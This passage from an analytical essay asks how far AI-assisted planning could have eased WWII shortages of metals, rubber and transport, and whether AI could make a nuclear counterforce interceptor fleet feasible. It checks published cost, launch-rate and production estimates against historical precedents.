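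Refitting an existing plant avoids much of this, which makes it more attractive in the West now than it was for engine makers in 1941. But it requires suitable plants and the machines to put in them.

As a rough estimate, AI could have cut the time it took to bring a wartime bomber plant to full production from 31 months to 20. This assumes it saved a quarter of the 18 months before the first plane, as in the invented project, and half of the 13 months between that plane and full production. A plant begun in February 1941 would then have reached full production in October 1942 instead of September 1943. The first saving is probably too generous, since wartime builders often got to work within weeks and had less paperwork to cut. The second depends on metal and parts arriving on time, and in 1942 they often didn't.

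## Which shortages of materials, energy and transport could no planner remove?

Between May 1941 and July 1943, American arms output multiplied, but the country's total output of industrial materials hardly changed. The monthly index in Moore (1944), *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials*, stayed between 132 and 139 for all 27 months (1939 = 100). Much of the metal in the new weapons must therefore have been diverted from civilian goods such as new cars.

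Moore warns that indexes with a fixed list of products tend to understate growth, because the fastest-growing products are usually new. The United States greatly expanded production of a few materials during the war. But it couldn't expand everything at once, since every new smelter or refinery used steel, machinery and labor that other programs needed. A planner, whether human or AI, could help by choosing early which materials to expand and which to divert from civilian use.

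### Aluminum, copper and steel

Most of the figures below come from the War Production Board.

| Material | Early output | Wartime output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | About 7 million pounds (1939) | 340 million pounds (1944) | Nearly 50 times |
| Aluminum | About 0.3 billion pounds (1939) | 1.8 billion pounds (1943) | About 6 times |
| Copper from US mines | About 0.7 million tons (1939) | About 1.1 million tons (1943) | About 1.5 times |
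| Steel | About 67 million tons (1940) | 89 million tons (1944) | 1.3 times |

The industries that grew fastest had started very small. By weight, the increase in steel output was almost 30 times the increase in aluminum.

Aluminum worried officials most at first, because planes depended on it. Making more of it required plants to refine the ore, smelters to turn it into metal and a lot of electricity. Output peaked in October 1943, 22 months after Pearl Harbor. By then the armed forces were cutting their aircraft schedules, and a surplus built up so quickly that producers closed about half of the country's smelting capacity in 1944.

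Magnesium producers overshot even further. In the week after Pearl Harbor, officials planned for 49 million pounds a month, mainly for the incendiary bombs they expected to need. Output reached 42 million in January 1944, but demand then fell, and the schedule for 1945 was only about 7.5 million. An AI might have noticed the surplus coming and moved some of the labor elsewhere, but it would have needed to know how many incendiaries the air forces would drop.

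Copper output was harder to expand because the mines had a limited amount of good ore. From 1942 the government paid extra for copper, lead and zinc produced above each mine's quota, which made it worthwhile to dig poorer ore. By 1944 these payments did more to maintain output than to raise it, as costs rose and miners left for the Army or better-paid factory jobs. Scrap, including fired cartridge cases shipped back from the battlefields, made up about 45 percent of that year's copper supply.

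Steel output grew by only a third in four years. Building new furnaces and mills required steel, so expansion slightly worsened the shortage before easing it. Several new steel plants were ready at the start of 1944, but the Board decided not to start them because existing plants could meet most needs.

The steel shortage had already prevented some ships from being built. In March 1942 the Maritime Commission, which ordered merchant ships, gave the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins a contract for 200 Liberty ships at a new yard in New Orleans. It cancelled the contract in July, after construction of the yard had begun, because it didn't have enough steel. In March, an AI planner could have compared the Commission's orders with the expected supply of steel plate and avoided starting the yard. It might also have found some of the steel that other shipyards were holding. Any further steel for Higgins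 would have had to be taken from other users.

Even when there was enough steel overall, the mills could run short of particular products. In late 1944 the armed forces suddenly wanted more wire for tires, communications and rope, and the three programs competed for the same supply. Aluminum sheet also ran short while ingots were plentiful. Aircraft companies had cut their orders that summer because they expected the war in Europe to end soon. The sheet mills had therefore let workers go, and couldn't easily rehire them when the Germans counterattacked in December.

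### How the United States ran short of rubber

Rubber was a more dangerous problem because the United States grew almost none. Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled most of Southeast Asia's plantations. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts the loss at 97 percent of the American supply. The stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons (2,240 pounds each), less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

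The simplest protection would have been to buy more rubber before the war. Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies that bought it, wanted to avoid wasting public money, and his buyers would pay no more than 18.5 cents a pound. In the summer of 1941 he also refused to pay for trains to carry rubber east from San Francisco, so the ships had to continue through the Panama Canal to New York instead of going back for more.

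Field estimates that buying and storing as much natural rubber as the synthetic plants made during the war would have cost the government about $780 million, while the synthetic program cost about $2.2 billion to build and run. His estimate assumes that growers would have sold another 1.34 million long tons at 20 cents a pound. This was more than the United States imported in 1941, and Jones thought that aggressive bidding would only make growers hold out for higher prices. But even at 40 cents a pound, the stockpile would have cost less than $1.4 billion.

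The government could also have paid farmers to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an Army major, recommended planting 400,000 acres, which would have produced about 71,000 long tons a year. Nothing came of his report. Congress voted money for guayule in March 1942, but the plants took four years to mature, so no planner starting then could have had mature plants before 1946. Farmers eventually plowed most of them under.

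### Decisions and construction

That left synthetic rubber, whose main type, GR-S or Buna S, combined about three parts of butadiene gas with one part of styrene. Chemical companies already made styrene, but butadiene had no commercial use, so there were no existing plants to take over. Producers could make it from petroleum or alcohol. Standard Oil of New Jersey had proposed a program based entirely on petroleum, and by late 1940 the government had settled on its basic design.

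| Step | Date | Months since the design |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design of the program | November 1940 | 0 |
| Jones cancels it | February 1941 | 3 |
| Pearl Harbor, with no butadiene plant begun | December 1941 | 13 |
| Officials add alcohol to the program | May 1942 | 18 |
| First butadiene plant completed | April 1943 | 29 |
| Three largest petroleum-based plants start up | 1944 | At least 38 |

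The first 13 months were mostly lost to indecision. In March 1941 Jones offered the four big tire companies money for small demonstration plants, but none for butadiene. If the government had gone ahead in November 1940 and construction had taken as long as it did after Pearl Harbor, the first butadiene plant would have opened around March 1942, just after Singapore fell. It might have taken longer, because a peacetime project would have had less claim on scarce equipment.

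Officials also spent some of the 16 months after Pearl Harbor making decisions, as they repeatedly raised their targets and changed the mix of processes. Construction could be fast. In August 1942, builders at Institute, West Virginia, started work on the units that turned butadiene and styrene into rubber, and the first units were running seven months later. At the peak, almost 7,000 people worked there in 12-hour shifts.

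| | Total rubber used in the US, long tons | GR-S output, long tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 781,000 | Almost none |
| 1942 | 394,000 | 3,700 |
| 1943 | 489,000 | 182,000 |
| 1944 | 711,000 | 670,000 |

Synthetic rubber production grew extraordinarily fast, but later than the government had planned. In September 1942, Roosevelt's committee on the rubber shortage warned that without immediate action the country faced "both a military and a civilian collapse." The committee hoped for 425,000 tons of the two main synthetics by the end of 1943, but thought that delays of only 120 days could cut this by more than half (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942, *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*). Time's *The Die Is Cast* predicted between 275,000 and 325,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1943 and called that "starvation rations." Actual output of all types that year was about 217,000 tons.

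Field argues that rubber shortages probably ruled out a successful invasion of France in 1943. He roughly estimates the rubber needed for the invasion from the increase in rubber use between 1943 and 1944. This estimate may be too high because some of the increase could have had other causes. Landing craft were also scarce, so more rubber alone would not have made the invasion possible.

### Alcohol or petroleum?

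The synthetic rubber program's worst technical mistake was relying so heavily on petroleum. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, compares the two sources of butadiene.

| Butadiene output, short tons | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| From alcohol | 129,685 | 361,731 |
| From petroleum | 27,750 | 195,874 |

Alcohol plants were simpler than petroleum plants, needed less equipment, and eventually ran at up to twice their intended capacity. Several petroleum plants had trouble reaching theirs. Petroleum plants also competed with refineries making aviation fuel, which needed the same ingredients and much of the same machinery. Petroleum was cheaper in the long run, and Standard Oil hoped for a profitable industry after the war, but the government needed rubber in 1943.

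Solo calculates that another 163,000 tons of alcohol-based capacity could have replaced all 415,500 tons of petroleum-based capacity. He assumes that the new alcohol plants, like the existing ones, would have run at nearly twice their rated capacity. Replacing the petroleum-based butadiene of 1944 would have raised the rubber program's use of alcohol by more than half, and the War Production Board reports that the country was already drawing on its alcohol stocks that year. There was plenty of surplus grain early in the war, but turning it into alcohol would have required more distilleries. Solo's broader point still seems right, because a larger share of alcohol plants would have produced more rubber when it was scarcest.

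An AI adviser could have improved this decision. Jones told the committee that he hadn't known rubber could come from alcohol: "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." He relied on a single part-time technical adviser and on committees from the industries that stood to benefit. Conant and colleagues found no recognized group of independent experts in charge of the technical decisions. Within days, an AI could have compared the processes, listed the equipment each one required and pointed out the conflict with aviation fuel. Nobody had run the petroleum process on a large scale, so the AI would have had limited evidence, but the Soviet Union had been making rubber from alcohol for years.

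AI could also have warned against some shortcuts. To get butadiene sooner, several plants used secondhand equipment or left out spare pumps and bypass valves, then had to shut down while workers installed the missing parts. Solo reports that experts consistently underestimated how long it would take to get complicated new processes working. An AI trained on their forecasts could easily have made the same mistake.

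### Making the rubber last

While the plants were under construction, the government had to reduce demand. Cars and trucks had a million tons of rubber on their wheels, much more than the government had in stock. The committee recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which it expected to make tires last nearly 40 percent longer. It also wanted to ration gasoline everywhere, even where it was plentiful, so that people would drive less and wear out fewer tires. The government adopted both measures, which saved rubber much sooner than a new factory could produce it.

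Collecting old rubber helped less. A public drive in the summer of 1942 brought in about 400,000 tons of scrap, but reclaiming plants already had enough for many months of work, and the rubber they produced was inferior. Rockoff (2007), in *Keep on Scrapping*, examined five wartime salvage drives and concluded that they did less for the economy than popular histories suggest.

### Electricity, oil and railways

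Aluminum smelters needed about ten kilowatt-hours of electricity for every pound of metal. The 1943 output of 1.8 billion pounds therefore required an average of roughly 2,000 megawatts. The government put many of the new smelters in the Pacific Northwest, where it had built the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams. Construction at Grand Coulee began in 1933, and its first large generator started up in October 1941. If the government had begun in 1941 and built at the same pace, the power would have arrived in 1949.

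The atomic bomb program also needed large amounts of power. The Army chose Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for its uranium plants partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority's power stations were nearby, and it also built a steam plant of about 238 megawatts there. Its reactors at Hanford, Washington, got power from the Columbia River dams. AI could have shortened the design work for a steam plant and helped grid operators send power where it was needed most. But the country had enough electricity for these programs largely because of dams it had started for other reasons during the Depression.

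Before the war, tankers brought about 95 percent of the East Coast's oil, mostly from the Gulf of Mexico. In early 1942 German submarines began sinking the tankers in large numbers, and railroads took over much of the traffic. They had carried hardly any oil to the region until then because tankers were much cheaper, but by 1943 they were moving more than 800,000 barrels a day in tank cars.

Total rail freight roughly doubled between 1940 and 1944, although railroads had only slightly more freight cars. They carried the extra freight by filling cars more fully, running them further and unloading them faster. Better management therefore relaxed transport more than any other physical limit, and an AI dispatcher might have achieved some of these gains sooner. However, the railroads had entered the war with idle cars and spare track, so a busy modern network would have less room for such gains.

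A pipeline could move oil more efficiently, but it required steel. In the fall of 1941 officials refused to allocate steel for a line from Texas to the East Coast, and they did not approve it until June 1942. Builders began the line, known as the Big Inch, that August and completed it a year later. It was 24 inches wide, ran about 1,250 miles and could carry some 300,000 barrels a day. The refusal delayed the pipeline by about nine months, not much less than the time it took to build. Officials had reason to hesitate, since in 1941 they needed the steel for ships and factories, and the submarines had not yet reached American waters.

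### Engineering around a shortage

Engineers could often ease a shortage by using a substitute. The electromagnets at Oak Ridge would have needed thousands of tons of copper, so the Army borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury for the coils instead. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, so the magnets worked just as well. The government got almost all of the silver back after the war.

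Most substitutes were worse than the materials they replaced. Ammunition makers saved copper by replacing brass with steel in many pistol cartridges and artillery cases. A steel case doesn't spring back as well after firing, which makes it more likely to jam in the gun, and it rusts without a protective coating. Synthetic rubber got hotter than natural rubber when a tire flexed. Factories had to blend it with natural rubber for most products and use natural rubber alone for airplane tires. The blends needed up to a third more labor and took longer to mill, so from January to August 1944 a shortage of milling machinery limited how much rubber the country could use.

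The need for blending sets a ceiling on total rubber use:

maximum rubber use = natural rubber available / share of natural rubber required

At the end of 1943 the United States had about 140,000 long tons of natural rubber left. If products needed an average of 30 percent natural rubber, roughly the overall requirement at the end of the war, that stock was enough for 467,000 tons of total rubber use. If better chemistry had lowered the share to 20 percent, it would have been enough for 700,000 tons. Reaching that total at 30 percent would have taken another 70,000 tons of natural rubber, about as much as Eisenhower's guayule fields would have produced in a year.

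The Rubber Survey Committee did not allow for this limit. Officials had told it that synthetic rubber would need no more than 10 percent natural rubber mixed in. As a result, unused stocks of synthetic rubber more than doubled in the first half of 1944 while natural rubber was running out. Solo thinks the country built more synthetic capacity than it could use.

AI could speed up the search for substitutes by ranking thousands of possible materials before chemists make any of them, but testing would still take time. In 1942 the committee believed that neoprene, another synthetic, was as good as natural rubber for combat tires, and recommended making another 20,000 tons a year. By February 1943, after further tests, the armed forces had decided to use neoprene in tires only as a last resort. Tire makers also rejected an improved synthetic, later called cold rubber, because they didn't want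 to readjust their machinery during the war.

A substitute can also create a new shortage. Truck tires could contain more synthetic rubber if manufacturers used rayon cord and special carbon blacks (fine soot that strengthens rubber), but both were scarce. Early in the war, lead was so plentiful that manufacturers used it in place of tin, zinc and aluminum. The government's stock of lead then fell from 265,000 tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944, about a month's supply. The War Production Board gives such substitution as one reason lumber and textiles, which were easy to get in 1942, were among the hardest materials to get in 1944. The other main reasons were rising military demand and a shortage of workers in those low-paying industries. An AI that tracked the whole economy could have predicted some of the shortages caused by substitution, which might have been more useful than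 finding the substitutes.

### The data-center boom

The current data center boom is a partial test of whether money and AI can overcome physical limits. Technology companies have enormous budgets and the best AI models to help them plan and design, but the International Energy Agency (2026), in *The Stated Policies Scenario*, still lists grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. It projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025.

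In 2025 buyers often waited two to four years for a large power transformer, and some makers of large gas turbines quoted waits of five years or more. AI can speed up the design of a substation, but the owner can't connect it until the transformer arrives. As with machine tools in 1941, if every customer designed faster, the queue would only grow unless manufacturers expanded. They also have reason to worry that orders will collapse after they have paid for new factories.

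An economy can divert a scarce input without a government plan, as it does with memory chips. When data-center builders outbid phone and computer makers for memory, those makers have to pay more or sell fewer devices. High prices then divert chips from consumers, much as wartime orders diverted steel from car buyers.

The data center boom is weak evidence of how much AI could relieve shortages. Demand for data centers has grown so fast that even a rapidly expanding supplier could fall behind, and nobody knows how long the waits would be without AI. The companies building data centers also use AI mainly in their own work, and they can't make a factory that produces electrical transformers run a night shift or order a utility to connect them first. A government at war could do both, and it could take transformers from less urgent projects.

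A country could also use AI to reduce its need for new equipment. Engineers might put a weapons plant on the site of a closed factory that still has a large grid connection, or schedule furnaces to run when other customers use less power. These measures could save years at particular sites. But if the country needed far more transformers than it had, it would still have to build the factories, obtain the special steel and copper, and wind the coils.

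## What would a counterforce fleet require, and which limits would bind first?

The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state trying to disarm a nuclear rival might want about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He thinks AI could make such a fleet affordable, and expects a country to need two to five years to build a disarming capability once it has a sufficient lead in AI. His forecast doesn't depend on better robots, so it concerns AI-directed labor rather than full automation.

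### What the fleet would contain

An attacker would need sensors to find a rival's weapons and interceptors to stop any that survived.

| Equipment | Estimated need | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Enough for continuous coverage (planned US number secret) | First US launch planned for 2028 |
| Underwater drones | "Enormous," according to Winter-Levy | Short endurance, limited communications |
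| Ground-based interceptors | Hundreds or thousands | 44 in the United States |
| Orbiting interceptors | Tens of thousands | Ground tests of components |
| Lasers to tell warheads from decoys | No agreed number | In development |

Satellites that can follow trucks are the easiest requirement to meet. Pimpale thinks the United States and China could each have continuous radar coverage by 2030 without any AI advantage. Submarines are much harder to find, because radar barely penetrates seawater. Satellites might detect their wakes in some conditions, but underwater drones would have to do much of the tracking. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that making even part of the ocean transparent would take a huge number of these drones.

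Pimpale allows two to four years for the whole surveillance system, and the satellites would probably take longest. He expects a new satellite to take at least a year or two even if AI does much of the engineering. A new submarine would take five to seven years at best, so an attacker in a hurry would have to rely on smaller vehicles. The same delay would prevent the rival from quickly replacing its submarines with quieter ones.

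### How many interceptors does one missile require?

Orbiting interceptors would try to hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and before it releases warheads and decoys. But in low orbit they circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach the missile in time.

According to the physicist Frederick Lamb's *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a solid-fuel ICBM typically burns for about 170 seconds. The defense probably couldn't fire during the first 45 seconds, and would usually need another 30 to decide whether the rocket was an attacking missile. That would leave the interceptor 95 seconds to reach the missile before it burned out, or 75 seconds if the missile burned for only 150.

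If interceptors were spread evenly around the Earth, the number needed would be roughly

interceptors = missiles launched together × (Earth's surface area / area one interceptor can cover in time)

The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of the distance it can travel. At a constant speed, cutting its flight time from 95 seconds to 75 would raise the number of interceptors needed by about 60 percent. Lamb's estimate of 4,000 interceptors for one missile implies that each one covers a circle only about 400 kilometers across.

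The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) made similar estimates for North Korean missiles. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated how large a system would have to be to meet President Donald Trump's 2025 order for a national missile shield. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports the CBO's figures.

| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Orbiting interceptors | Interceptors per missile |
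|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society, liquid fuel, almost automatic firing | 4 | 1,600 | 400 |
| American Physical Society, liquid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | 10 | 5,500 | 550 |
| CBO | 10 | 7,800 | 780 |
| Lamb, solid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | 10 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Pimpale | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Much of the spread comes from missile type, since liquid-fuel missiles generally burn longer. Pimpale's figure starts from a round 10,000 interceptors per missile, which makes it more cautious than Lamb's. Lamb assigns only one interceptor to each missile, so a single failure would let a missile through.

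Ten missiles is also a small attack. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, give the example of a Russian submarine with 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. They see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. Pimpale agrees that defense against an intact arsenal is implausible, but he assumes a first strike would already have destroyed most of it.

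The interceptors would also wear out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the CBO's warning that drag from the thin upper atmosphere could bring them down within about five years. This limits how large a fleet a given factory can support:

largest lasting fleet = annual output × years each interceptor lasts

If each interceptor lasts five years, maintaining a fleet of 100,000 requires 20,000 new ones a year. A factory that made 10,000 a year could sustain a fleet of at most 50,000. Deploying the full 100,000 in three years would require building more than 90 interceptors a day. By comparison, SpaceX began launching its Starlink communications satellites in large batches in 2019 and had about 10,000 in orbit by 2026.

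### Could AI make the fleet ten times cheaper?

Pimpale puts the cost of 100,000 interceptors at about $20 billion. He assumes each weighs 1,000 kilograms and costs $100,000 to make. A reusable rocket such as SpaceX's Starship would launch them for $100 a kilogram, so launch and hardware would cost $10 billion each. At the current price he gives, about $1,600 a kilogram, launch alone would cost $160 billion.

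The hardware price is harder to justify. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for several thousand orbiting interceptors, of $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. Mass production would lower this even without AI. If costs fell as fast as labor hours did on Liberty ships, increasing production from 4,000 interceptors to 100,000 would lower the price to about $500,000 each. AI would then have to cut the price by another factor of five.

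The CBO's estimates imply a cost of more than $20 million per orbiting interceptor, including development and launch, compared with Pimpale's equivalent figure of $200,000. The CBO puts the whole missile shield at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Roughly $1 trillion of that is for acquisition, and about 70 percent of the acquisition money goes to orbiting interceptors. The cost per interceptor assumes that the government replaces all 7,800 every five years, buying about 31,000 in total.

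*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much AI could save.

| Type of spending | Share of total | What it mostly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Engineers, analysis, test hardware |
| Sales, general and administrative | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts |
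| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, factory engineers, materials, components |

He concludes that AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. If AI did all of the work in the first two rows for free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their costs, so their products would be two to three times cheaper. This assumption is generous, because some of the money in those rows buys propellant and test equipment. To make the products ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of revenues by a factor of three to five.

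Pimpale replies that suppliers' prices also include a lot of engineering cost. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. Most of the difference covers development and testing, spread over a few sales. This is a good reason to expect large savings, but high volume would produce many of them anyway. An order for 100,000 star trackers would make the development cost per unit trivial, whoever did the engineering.

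Silo costs limit the savings on ground-based interceptors. Pimpale expects the price of an interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but each one now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labor. If the silo's cost stayed the same, the combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, or by a factor of a little less than four. Pimpale suggests putting several interceptors in one battery, which would help lower the cost per interceptor.

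### From cheaper to faster

Lower costs speed up a buildup when money limits it. A government that can afford three production lines instead of one can get its interceptors sooner if it can equip and staff all three. It can also order parts before it is sure it needs them. But cheaper engineering doesn't by itself increase the supply of rocket motors or launches.

Pimpale largely accepts this. He writes that launches and production lines would determine how long it would take to field the interceptors, and he allows three to five years for construction. He is also unsure how much AI could help with mass production, because a lot of manufacturing knowledge has never been written down. These cautions are sensible, but the three to five years is still a judgment that he doesn't derive from the number of factories, motors or launches available.

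At 1,000 kilograms each, 100,000 interceptors would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which gives a rough idea of how long they would take to launch. SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket about 165 times in 2025. At that rate, launching the fleet would take 26 years, even if every flight carried 23 tonnes, the most the rocket can lift when SpaceX doesn't recover it. Starship, which SpaceX designed to carry about 100 tonnes, would need 1,000 flights, or nearly one a day for three years. Each year after that, replacing a fifth of the fleet would take another 200 flights.

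Lighter interceptors would need much less propellant and far fewer launches. The American Physical Society estimates that a defense against one solid-fuel North Korean missile would require about 1,000 tonnes in orbit. At that rate, a defense against ten missiles would require about 10,000 tonnes, or 100 Starship flights. Better engineering could therefore save years by making interceptors lighter, which is a more convincing route from AI design to a faster buildup than lower salaries.

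Flight testing and setting up production lines would probably limit the interceptor buildup before launch did, because nobody has yet shown that the interceptors work and no factory makes them in quantity. Launch would become the bottleneck only if the new production lines succeeded. The order could be different for sensors, because companies already make radar satellites. Shortages of chips or power equipment could delay either program.

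### How fast has output grown recently?

Recent growth in related industries has been uneven.

| Product | Earlier output | Later output | Average annual growth | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon launches | 26 in 2020 | About 165 in 2025 | 45% | – |
| US 155 mm artillery shells | About 14,000 a month in early 2022 | About 40,000 a month in 2025 | About 40% | 100,000 a month by late 2025 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors | About 500 in 2024 | About 620 in 2025 | 24% | 2,000 a year |

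These rates are far below the American rate in 1942, when output of combat munitions more than quadrupled. The United States was then converting its whole economy to war production, which no government has since done to make shells or interceptors.

The shell program had plenty of money and a simple, familiar product, yet it reached less than half of its target on time, partly because a new Texas plant for making the metal shell bodies fell behind schedule. Patriot interceptors, which defend against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, have a more complicated supply chain. In 2024 a shortage of seekers, the sensors that guide the missile to its target, delayed plans to expand production in Japan. Lockheed Martin, the main manufacturer, agreed in January 2026 to increase production to 2,000 interceptors a year under a seven-year deal with the US government.

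Solid rocket motors are a common bottleneck because many missiles need them and few companies make them. The number of large American suppliers fell from six in the 1990s to two by the late 2010s, and for years a single domestic company made ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient in their propellant. New firms have since entered the business, but they need buildings where workers can safely mix and cast explosive material. The military also has to test each motor before it can go into a missile. AI could design a motor quickly, but the propellant would still take days to cure.

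The closest precedent for homeland missile defense is also the slowest. In 2013 the United States decided to expand from 30 interceptors to 44 by 2017, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* still lists 44, and the Atlantic Council reports a plan to add 20 more starting in 2028. These figures reflect a policy of defending only against small attacks, so they don't show how fast a determined government could build interceptors.

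Falcon launches are the most encouraging precedent for a fast buildup. But SpaceX could reuse its boosters, so it didn't have to build a whole new rocket for every flight. An interceptor that hits its target destroys itself, and one that never fires eventually falls out of orbit, so both would have to be replaced.

### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build part of such a fleet for defense. Golden Dome, the program that followed Trump's 2025 order, is supposed to combine interceptors on land, at sea and in space. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

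The schedule is now much longer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described two stages in September. The first, due by 2028, would mainly connect existing systems to defend against an attack on the country's leaders or one by a smaller nuclear state. The second would add newer technology by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimators misunderstand his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on the design.

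Orbiting interceptors have passed the first of four milestones. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had completed ground tests, which included moving data from sensors to interceptors and running propulsion systems. Flight tests will begin in 2027. Defense One (2026) reports that his office would award larger contracts for a full constellation only if it judged the constellation feasible, and that he told lawmakers he wouldn't begin production if the interceptors were unaffordable.

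A lack of funding may stop the program before limited factory capacity does. Congress provided $5.6 billion for orbiting interceptors in 2025, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September 2026 that another $18 billion requested for Golden Dome was unlikely to pass. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that Guetlein warned the effort would probably end without more money.

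This makes Golden Dome a poor guide to the fastest possible schedule. A government with a large AI lead and a strong reason to hurry could pay for several designs at once and start building factories before the tests ended. The Army Air Forces took the same gamble with the B-29, which went into production with engines that caught fire. A fault in the interceptors would be harder to fix, because mechanics couldn't reach them in orbit.

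### The rival's response

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI, because an attack on a rival's nuclear forces would have to be almost perfect and the rival would keep adapting. They cite the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may be right, but argues that one side's lead in AI could upset the balance.

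Some countermeasures could be put in place much faster than the fleet could be built. Pimpale estimates that a country could hide its mobile launchers under radar-blocking mesh, or build decoys, within a few months. Adding missiles and submarines would take longer, but rivals are already doing it. SOFX, summarizing a 2025 forecast by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, reports that China's ICBM force may grow from 400 to 700 by 2035, and that its submarines may be able to carry at least 132 missiles, up from 72.

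Each addition could raise the number of interceptors the attacker needs. If both sides build at a steady rate, and ignoring replacements,

years to finish = interceptors needed at the start / (interceptors built per year − yearly growth in the number needed)

Suppose the attacker needs 40,000 interceptors to stop ten missiles and builds 20,000 a year. It finishes in two years if the rival does nothing. If the rival adds two missiles a year to the number that could survive and launch together, the attacker needs 8,000 more interceptors each year and takes three years and four months. If the rival adds five a year, the attacker never catches up.

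Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the economics of this race. In his example, interceptors become worth building once they cost $100,000 each and the missiles they stop cost $1 million. That may work for ground-based interceptors if they can pick out the warheads, but it doesn't work for interceptors in orbit, because thousands must be up there for one to be in the right place. With Lamb's figure of 4,000 interceptors per missile and Pimpale's price of $200,000 for each one in orbit, stopping one more missile would cost $800 million, while the American Physical Society puts the cost of an additional ICBM at about $20 million.

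The rival would therefore come out ahead if more than one in 40 of its extra missiles survived the attack and could launch together. Missiles in fixed silos wouldn't easily meet that standard, and the $20 million figure excludes the warhead and launcher. But one surviving submarine could launch more than ten missiles. The attacker would do better to combine several kinds of defense, as Pimpale proposes, although it would then have to expand several industries at once.

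He also expects the side with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another. That is plausible if the answer is a software update, which operators could send to the whole fleet in a day. If the answer required a new sensor or a more powerful engine, the attacker would have to launch new interceptors, and replacing 100,000 of them at 20,000 a year would take five years.

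*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that years of construction would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system. It argues that this time would most help a country with its own AI industry, such as China, and would help Russia much less. An attacker could hide some of its preparations, since radar satellites have civilian uses. It would be much harder to disguise tens of thousands of interceptors, or the factories and daily launches needed to keep them in orbit.

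## Could machines that build machines remove the limits?

People would staff the factories that make Pimpale's interceptors, as they staffed the factories that made bombers in the Second World War. Under full automation, machines would do that work too. A country could build robots to make up for a shortage of workers, and have the robots make any machine tools it lacked. Both shortages would then ease as fast as the machines could build another stock of machines like themselves.

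Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks machines that build machines would remove the main reason economies grow slowly. A country now gains little by building factories faster than its workforce grows, because it would lack workers to run the extra ones. The United States therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also build the machines that run them, reinvesting far more would be worthwhile, and growth would compound.

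### An economy with two products

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Economists call this rate the von Neumann growth rate.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and power plants. In a year, one machine can build either one new machine or a third of a power plant, and every machine needs the electricity from one power plant. Adding a machine and its power plant therefore takes four machine-years of work, so

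growth rate = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% a year

With 100 machines, 25 would build machines and 75 would build power plants. A year later there would be 125 of each. The economy would double about every 3.1 years, and no other split would let both machines and power plants grow faster.

The first doubling takes longer if the economy starts with the wrong mix. The last two columns of the table show an economy with 100 power plants but only 20 machines.

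| Year | Balanced start: machines and power plants (each) | Short of machines: machines | Short of machines: power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 195 | 115 | 115 |
| 4 | 244 | 144 | 144 |
| 5 | 305 | 180 | 180 |
| 6 | 381 | 225 | 225 |

For two years the second economy builds only machines, because it already has more power plants than it needs. The number of power plants takes about five and a half years to double. The next doubling takes 3.1 years, the same as in the balanced economy.

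Longer hours would speed up both economies. If the machines worked two shifts a day instead of one, and the power plants also ran at night, the growth rate would rise to 50 percent without any extra equipment.

### The same calculation for American industry

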